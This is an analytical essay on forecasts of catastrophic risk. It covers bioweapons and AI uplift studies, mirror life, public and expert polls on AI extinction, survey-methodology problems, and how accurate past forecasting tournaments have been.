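Biological attacks have killed few people in modern times. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. No terrorist group has killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and the clearest modern case of a state doing so is Japan's use of disease against China during the Second World War. Williams reports that most forecasters in the tournament counted only successful attacks, which gave them a historical rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions.

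Groups that tried hard also failed. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, worked on biological weapons from 1990 to 1994 but is not known to have killed anyone with them. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used nerve gas. The other most serious terrorist attempt, by al-Qaeda, also failed. States have had far more money, but their interest seems to have declined. After 2001, the US government cut its estimate of how many countries had offensive biological weapons programmes by at least a quarter from its peak of 13.

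An attacker may also have good reasons not to want such a weapon. Tournament forecasters pointed out that an epidemic is hard to aim and may spread to the attacker's own side. Guns, poisons and bombs are cheaper and more predictable. These reasons apply most strongly to governments and to terrorists with political goals. They do not apply to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, but such people are rare, and very few of them are competent virologists.

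The most developed explanation for the failures is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from experienced colleagues. A written procedure leaves out much of what a good laboratory worker knows, such as how healthy cells look or which small departure from the instructions will ruin a week's work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that expertise and organisation were serious obstacles for past weapons programmes. A review on Eukaryote Writes Blog notes that much of the book is about how knowledge passes between people inside an organisation. Secrecy makes that harder, because members of a clandestine group can't easily ask outsiders for help or move freely between teams.

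If this is right, published research and cheaper equipment matter less than they appear to, because a terrorist could have every relevant paper and still be years from a working weapon.

### Can AI teach tacit knowledge?

AI Frontiers argues the opposite. Until recently, people needed years of training before they were given access to dangerous pathogens and could start learning to work with them. An AI that can suggest why an experiment failed might do part of an experienced colleague's job. The Virology Capabilities Test was an attempt to measure that ability with questions about practical problems.

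Critics replied that answering questions isn't the same as working in a laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the evidence that AI increases the danger and found the studies immature and often speculative. The best way to settle the matter is to test whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, as the nonprofit Active Site did in the summer of 2025.

The study randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The novices had eight weeks and all the materials they needed, but very little instruction, to complete three basic tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Only 6.6% of the internet group (about five people) completed all three, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people).

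Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, but the groups were too small for much confidence in the ranking.

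The trial supports the tacit knowledge argument, at least for the models of mid-2025. It had so few successes that it could have missed a modest benefit, but the median prediction implied about 21 successes in the AI group, and a gap that large would have been hard to miss. A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. AI evidently helped novices much more with reasoning through problems than with laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

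After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer AI. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, and 1.3% if half of all participants did. They therefore expected ten times as many successful novices to raise the risk only about fourfold, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles too.

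The forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. There is some reason to doubt these forecasts, because earlier experts badly misjudged the troubleshooting test. AI models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what today's models could teach. But although experts underestimated how soon AI could answer virologists' questions, they later overestimated how soon it would make beginners good at laboratory work.

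### Other replies to the low estimates

A record with no major attacks is weak evidence about the risk when the risk is small. If the chance of a major attack were 6% a year, the probability of fifty years without one would be less than 5%. At 1.5% a year it would be 47%, and at 0.3% it would be 86%. The record can therefore rule out the highest estimates but can barely distinguish between the institute's two medians. It would be even less informative if technology had recently changed the risk, and most teams in the tournament thought that technology would change it.

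Sceptics and some tournament forecasters also interpret failed attempts differently. Sceptics treat the Aum Shinrikyo cult's failure as evidence that biological weapons are hard to make. Some forecasters preferred to count attempts as well as successful attacks, along with cases in which a group would have used a biological weapon if it could have got one. On that view, the cult shows that some groups intend to use these weapons, and that the difficulty of making them has protected the world. If AI or better equipment removes that difficulty, past failures will be a poor guide to future risk.

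Dangerous pathogens can also escape from laboratories by accident. The Hoover Institution describes Janet Parker, a medical photographer who in 1978 became the last person to die of smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that was studying the virus, which presumably reached her through an air duct. World Health Organization inspectors had already told the laboratory that its working conditions were unsafe. The Hoover Institution also warns that norms against banned weapons are weakening. Russia, North Korea and Syria have all used chemical weapons against dissidents and faced few lasting consequences, and experts fear that restraint over biological weapons could weaken too.

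The largest uncertainty about accidents is whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory leak, which scientists still dispute. If it did, people have already caused an epidemic far above the threshold of 100,000 deaths, and a yearly risk of 0.3% looks too low. If it did not, the recent record gives much less reason for alarm. An estimate that combines accidents with attacks therefore depends partly on how the pandemic began. The same dispute affects a bet about biological disasters between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

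### Mirror life

One biological danger, mirror bacteria, is like assemblers in that nobody has built one yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, and life on Earth uses one form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout, so many of the body's defences might fail to recognise it, just as a left-handed glove doesn't fit a right hand.

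In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues called for a broad discussion of the danger of mirror bacteria. They published it with a technical report of almost 300 pages. The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards the technology. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes their judgement that the ability to make mirror bacteria was "at least a decade away". Two of the signatories later gave the timeline in Think Global Health as 10 to 30 years, or roughly 2034 to 2054.

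The scientists closest to the work gave this timeline, and those who had hoped to build mirror cells were arguing against their own research, which makes it more credible than a warning from people with nothing to lose. But it estimates only when mirror bacteria *could* exist. The signatories did not give a year by which they thought mirror bacteria were 50% likely to exist, or a probability that the organisms would escape and cause a disaster. They were also trying to prevent anyone from building them, so their estimate of what was technically possible could be right even if 2054 passes without mirror bacteria.

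Later discussion has focused more on what to prohibit than on when mirror life might become possible. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes mirror biology as still in its infancy. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that many scientists expect whole mirror organisms to become possible eventually, and that some are pressing for a ban or strict limits on the research. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, though he was one of the 38 signatories.

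In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) explains that preventing mirror life is harder than agreeing about it. Individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, and studying them may reveal something about how life works. Scientists therefore have to decide how far towards a complete organism this research should go. Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, and how soon it becomes possible will depend partly on that decision.

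## What does the public expect?

Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten human survival. But when researchers ask the public and experts the same questions about AI, the public predicts slower progress and fewer disasters than experts do. These findings are compatible because people can fear something without thinking it likely, and many polls ask only about the fear.

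### Belief in extinction before the alarm about AI

*Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) surveyed almost 600 people online and found that 45% believed humans will become extinct. Many of them thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others expected it to take 5,000 years or more. The question had no deadline, so the 45% is hard to compare with estimates for this century. The figure is surprisingly low given that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so many of the other 55% were presumably unsure or thinking of a nearer future.

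*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports an online survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, conducted in early 2013 with quotas to match each country's population by age, sex and region. Participants rated how likely it was that "humans will be wiped out in the next 100 years" on a scale from 0 (almost no chance) to 10 (practically certain). Overall, 24% put the chance at 50% or more, ranging from 19% in Britain to 30% in the United States. 54% gave at least an even chance that "our existing way of life" would end.

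The average estimate for extinction was about 25%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Comparing an average with medians exaggerates the gap, though. Only 39% of Randle and Eckersley's participants chose 30% or higher, so the median participant gave extinction a 20% chance at most. The scale also had nothing between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so anyone who thought the risk was 4% had to choose a number much too low or much too high.

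Randle and Eckersley doubted that participants had carefully assessed the risk, and thought their answers expressed "a more general uncertainty and fear about the future". Their data give this some support. People who worried more about their own lives, including old age, money and loneliness, tended to rate extinction as more likely. This correlation (0.23) was almost as strong as the one for worry about global problems (0.26). But both are weak, and each kind of worry accounts for only 5% to 7% of the variation in the estimates.

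Among people who put the chance of extinction at 50% or higher, 58% agreed that we face "a final conflict between good and evil", compared with 29% of the rest. But they were no more likely than the rest to agree that people need to transform their way of life.

### Polls about AI and human survival

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In an early poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share fell to 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 36% at the end of 2024, according to the trade website MarketingProfs, while AI was improving quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 concern was well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives.

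Pollsters have also asked people how likely the disaster is. In October 2025, YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June 2026 thought human extinction from AI was likely. Opinion may have changed in those seven months, but the question wording and the people surveyed also differed.

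The subject became front-page news in September 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The following week, Public First polled 2,064 Americans for Politico. SmarterArticles reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain.

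The highest figure comes from a poll published at the end of that month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). The combined 73% is not evidence that most Americans expect such a disaster, because the question was only about a possibility, and someone who gives it a 1% chance can honestly say they are very concerned.

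People who are concerned fear different things. Quinnipiac University asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Respondents had to choose, so more than a third may fear independent AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

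Americans' general view of AI is easier to establish. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with differently worded questions and found more people negative about AI than positive in each. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Roser included only surveys that chose people at random, because opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can be badly wrong. Yahoo's figure of 53% comes from YouGov's opt-in panel, so its sample is weaker than the one behind Quinnipiac's 73%, although Yahoo's question is more informative.

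Negative feelings about AI have not risen steadily as it has improved. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). A person can be concerned about AI in daily life without having any opinion on extinction.

American figures may also overstate how worried the rest of the world is. Gallup found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (reported in Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

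### Pandemics, nanotechnology and other fears

AI looks less frightening when it has competition. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction:

| Cause | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |
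| A volcano, tsunami or similar event | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% |
| The bees dying out | 11% |

Fewer still mention AI when they aren't given a list of options. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, let people answer in their own words, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

The experts in the 2022 tournament ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 750 times their estimate for non-human causes, including asteroids. The public's choice of asteroids is more reasonable than this comparison suggests, because YouGov's question set no deadline and a very large asteroid will probably hit the Earth eventually.

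The 16% who chose AI in August are harder to reconcile with the 53% who, two months later, thought it likely to destroy humanity. Humanity can go extinct only once, so the chances of all the causes cannot add up to more than 100%. If three other causes are all likelier than AI, AI's chance must be below 25%. To be consistent, many of the people who called this disaster "likely" would therefore have to give it less than a 25% chance. The comparison isn't exact, because YouGov surveyed different people each time, and some may have counted a nuclear war started by AI as a nuclear war. Still, it is a good reason not to read "somewhat likely" as "more than 50%".

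Public opinion on engineered pathogens is much less clear, because these polls don't separate them from natural diseases. YouGov's list had only "a pandemic", and Randle and Eckersley's list of 23 global worries had a single entry for epidemics, pandemics and outbreaks. Specialists think the distinction is crucial, and at the 2008 Oxford conference the median estimate of the probability of extinction was forty times higher for an engineered pandemic than for a natural one. The 26% who chose a pandemic may mostly have been thinking of something like Covid-19, which specialists wouldn't expect to end humanity.

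Nanotechnology is missing from these surveys. YouGov's full list included zombies and aliens, but anyone worried about gray goo would have had to choose "other", an option 5% of respondents picked. Randle and Eckersley's list of 23 worries included online bullying but not nanotechnology or AI.

In a separate poll, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. That is within the range of its earlier results for AI alone, so most of these people probably had AI in mind.

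### The same questions for the public and experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gives the fairest comparison, since members of the public answer the same questions as the experts and superforecasters. These results come from two rounds in spring 2026, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and in the institute's report on major risks:

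| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task AI completes by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI's importance in 2040, on a ten-point scale | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 42% | 58% | 70% |

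The first three rows are medians. For the software questions, AI has to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert the stated time. The importance scores are averages among people who answered the question twice, nine months apart. The scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. On average, the public expects AI to matter a little more than credit cards, while experts expect it to matter about as much as electricity. Experts and superforecasters had raised their scores since the previous summer, while the public's scores had barely changed.

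The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 and then diverged, so the public's later date doesn't come from a much lower opinion of what AI could do soon. When the survey began, AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The public's median answers imply that this length would double to 3 hours within about eight months, then take about ten more years to reach 8 hours, which is less than one and a half further doublings. The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one.

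AI passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon on this measure at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, AI would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027, earlier than all three groups predicted.

The gap over disasters may come partly from what people imagine a disaster to be. The threshold for a major AI harm event is 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, far short of the end of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panellists most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Someone who pictures an AI disaster as a war between humans and robots may not think of a faulty program that cuts off a city's electricity in winter.

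### Why alarmed people can forecast fewer disasters

A poll percentage measures how many people hold a view, not how probable they think an event is. If 27% of voters think extinction from AI is likely, the typical voter is among the other 73% and may give it a very low chance. The panel's median of 35% for a major AI harm event is that typical person's estimate, so it is easy to reconcile with Jain's poll.

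The surveys' different time frames can also explain part of the gap. Public First asked whether AI would destroy humanity "someday", while the panel asked about harm by 2050. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in 2080 could report a high risk in the first survey and a fairly low one in the second. The public's later date for software tasks makes this explanation more plausible, because people who expect AI to improve slowly should expect fewer AI disasters by any given year.

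But different deadlines can't reconcile all of these answers. An extinction caused by AI before 2050 would count as a major AI harm event, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than such an event. Half of the public gave such an event a chance of 35% or less. If the panel resembles the people polled, many who call extinction likely must either expect it after 2050 or mean something much weaker than "probable" by "likely".

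Much of the public's dislike of AI also has nothing to do with extinction or even very powerful machines. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 62% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. In the expert panel study, two-thirds of the public and 68% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, which could happen even if chatbots never improved.

Experts seem to expect bigger effects from AI than the public does, both good and bad. They are more likely to predict a major AI disaster, but also more likely to think AI will be good for the country. Among experts, 73% expect AI to make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. Someone who thinks AI will matter only slightly more than credit cards can still dislike it, but has less reason to expect either a catastrophe or a cure for cancer.

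The timing of the surveys may have widened the gap. The panel answered from April to June 2026, before the warnings that September, and the public's forecasts may have risen since. Timing can't explain the whole gap, because the Yahoo poll, taken almost a year before those warnings, found that a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

Some people may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought about it much. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly, while a quarter thought extinction likely but did not. SmarterArticles points out that the largest protest about AI safety, held in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people.

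However, low turnout is only weak evidence that the fear is insincere. People may think marching would achieve nothing, or they may have more urgent problems, such as paying for healthcare. Most do support action when pollsters ask about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 47% said American AI companies should slow down, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. These policies would make sense even to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is only 1%.

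## How much do the answers depend on the question and on who replies?

Rewording a question has moved forecasts of advanced AI by almost seventy years and estimates of extinction risk by a factor of several hundred thousand. It is harder to measure how much the answers depend on who replies, because people who ignore a survey rarely say what they think.

### Tasks or occupations

In 2023, AI Impacts asked about complete automation in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Another 774 answers were about "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts told both groups to consider only whether automation was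 feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation only by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Some respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical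 work.

Grace and colleagues got 2047 and 2116 by averaging respondents' probabilities, not by taking the median answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and they fitted a curve to each person's pairs to show how that person's probability rose over time. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 95%, 45% and 10% chance of existing by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. Grace and colleagues also included people who wrote "never" in the average, giving them a date 100 million years away.

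The format of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half were asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) when respondents gave years and 34 years away (about 2057) when they gave probabilities. People may avoid very distant years in the first format and high probabilities in the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight.

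Some evidence favours fixed probabilities. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. People's accuracy in the first round predicted their accuracy in the last better when they used fixed probabilities (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.26). But some people found that format confusing and gave answers in an impossible order. A format can also identify the best forecasters well and still make everyone's dates too early.

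Wording also affected the estimates of extinction. AI Impacts asked one group for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median was 5%. It asked another group for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. A third group considered only the next 100 years, and its median was 5%, the same as the first group's with no deadline.

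Trends are more reliable than the dates because AI Impacts repeats its questions. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier for both tasks and occupations, and the date for occupations moved by 48 years. For tasks, even the 34 years from the fixed-year format in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Karger and colleagues also surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside the 2022 tournament. The median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The researchers then showed the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction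 from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

The estimate of total risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government that believed the first figure would spend enormous sums on prevention, but if it believed the second, it would probably worry more about everyday hazards.

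The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a "1 in 20" chance more alarming than a "5%" chance, so someone expressing mild concern might choose a lower probability when answering in odds. Some people also mistake 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500, and a very worried person who made that mistake could have typed a very large X.

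The lower figures may be no more accurate than the higher ones. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else listed. But examples can also help people estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, he raised his guess to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000.

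Someone who answers "5%" may therefore mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who claimed to be an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause extinction at about 15%. Comparisons between risks seem to change less with the answer format than the estimates themselves do. The public's estimate for AI was 40% of its estimate for all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds, although both estimates were much lower in odds.

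Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that the researchers' 5% has the same problem. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she argues that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That isn't fully convincing, because the public's median was also 5% before it collapsed. Her better argument is that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher estimates than those who haven't. If considering other rare events made people lower their estimates, some of these researchers should have lowered theirs already. As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

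Grace accepts that the 5% covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Nobody knows how much of the probability was for extinction, and it may have been a small part.

### Predicting what the panel will say

The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel wanted a question about the speed of AI progress that they could score in 2030, even if people still disagreed then about how fast progress had been. They described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) first reported this in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

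*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticised the question, and a writer who uses the name titotal then explained why a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate, expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, and answer 23%. Or suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

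0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15% = 28%

so the expert should answer 28%, despite believing that the chance is only 20%.

The organisers corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. They defended the indirect question, saying that it would let them check the panel's accuracy and that their main findings did not depend on it. But even with the correction, we don't know what the experts themselves believed. The 23% also probably mixes answers to different questions. Titotal suspected that many had misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

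The mistake doesn't affect the panel's later estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, because panelists were told to assume each scenario. But it makes the 23% unreliable as a weight for combining those estimates into an overall risk.

The options also included nothing slower than the "slow" scenario, in which household robots could already make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Anyone who expected less would have had to treat "slow" as the nearest match.

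### Who answers the invitation?

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply, which would make the whole profession look more worried than it is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who received an invitation in 2023 and didn't answer it. She thought such surveys attract junior researchers and people "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

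Grace replies that 15% of the researchers contacted took part, which is normal or better for a survey of this size. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered each participant $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment. This is the best evidence that committed activists aren't the reason for the 5%, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote their views on it.

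Convinced sceptics may still have stayed away. A researcher who has thought about extinction and finds the idea absurd may recognise the organisers, follow the invitation's links to earlier surveys and decide not to help. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people a quick way to explain why they were declining, but only 12 did so, too few to show much about the tens of thousands who said nothing. Two of the 12 mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

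In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. If researchers with this view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, then, roughly calculated, just under half of those invited would hold it, and the true median would be below 5%. If they were five times as likely to reply, more than a fifth of those invited would still hold it. A modest bias could therefore change the headline figure, but only an enormous one would mean that very few researchers are this worried.

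O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more people, but AI Impacts puts their response rate at only 4%. Grace also criticises them for reporting no attempt to measure non-response bias and for apparently excluding 20% of completed surveys. She is not a neutral judge, because their survey rivals her own. A low response rate does not by itself make a sample biased, but this one leaves more room for bias because the views of 96% of those invited are unknown.

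The two surveys' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Misinformation was the most common concern in both, at 77% and 86%.

The two surveys seem to conflict mainly because O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, in response to which 3% named existential risk, while AI Impacts named a disaster and asked how likely it was. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that a larger group mentioned controlling future AI or aligning it with human aims, so even the 3% depends on how the researchers sorted the answers.

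Selection may be a bigger problem in the 2022 tournament, where the expert groups were much smaller. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated existential risk as a priority. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Those experts were certainly a selected group, but nobody measured the participants' personalities, so the reader's explanation is a guess.

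### Averaging answers that differ a thousandfold

Even with a perfect question and a representative sample, researchers would have to choose how to combine the answers. On AI Impacts' broadest question about extinction, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The gap can be much wider when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If five people put a risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 6.2%.

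The mean can still be the right choice if one of the five answers is correct and nobody can tell which. There is then a one in five chance that the risk is 30%, and a government would be foolish to ignore that. But if all five people are making rough guesses at the same number, and such guesses tend to be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, it makes more sense to average the orders of magnitude. The usual method is to take the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together. Here it is about 0.12%.

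A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of the 163 tournament participants who estimated the risk of extinction from AI answered exactly 0%. To use the geometric mean, an analyst would have to leave out these answers or replace them with a tiny number, and the choice of number could change the result considerably. The median avoids this problem because it is hardly affected by whether the lowest answers are zero or one in a billion.

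These averages don't show how unsure each person is. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's uncertainty about their own answers, which a chart of best guesses would leave out.

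## How accurate have earlier estimates been?

Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction fairly, because nobody will be left to score them if it happens, and the lowest estimate will get the best score if it doesn't. One scoring rule, for example, deducts the square of the probability a forecaster gave to an event that didn't happen. Under this rule, if humanity survives to 2100, the 2022 tournament's superforecasters will lose 0.000014 points for giving extinction from AI a 0.38% chance, and its experts will lose 0.0009 for giving it 3%. The superforecasters would score better even if the experts had judged the danger correctly and humanity had been lucky.

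Anyone can check hundreds of a weather forecaster's 3% forecasts and see whether it rained about 3% of the time. Estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked this way, so researchers score people on short-range questions about the same subjects, such as how well AI will do on a test in three years. They hope the scores show whose judgement to trust about the rest of the century.

### The tournament's first results

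By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
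|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

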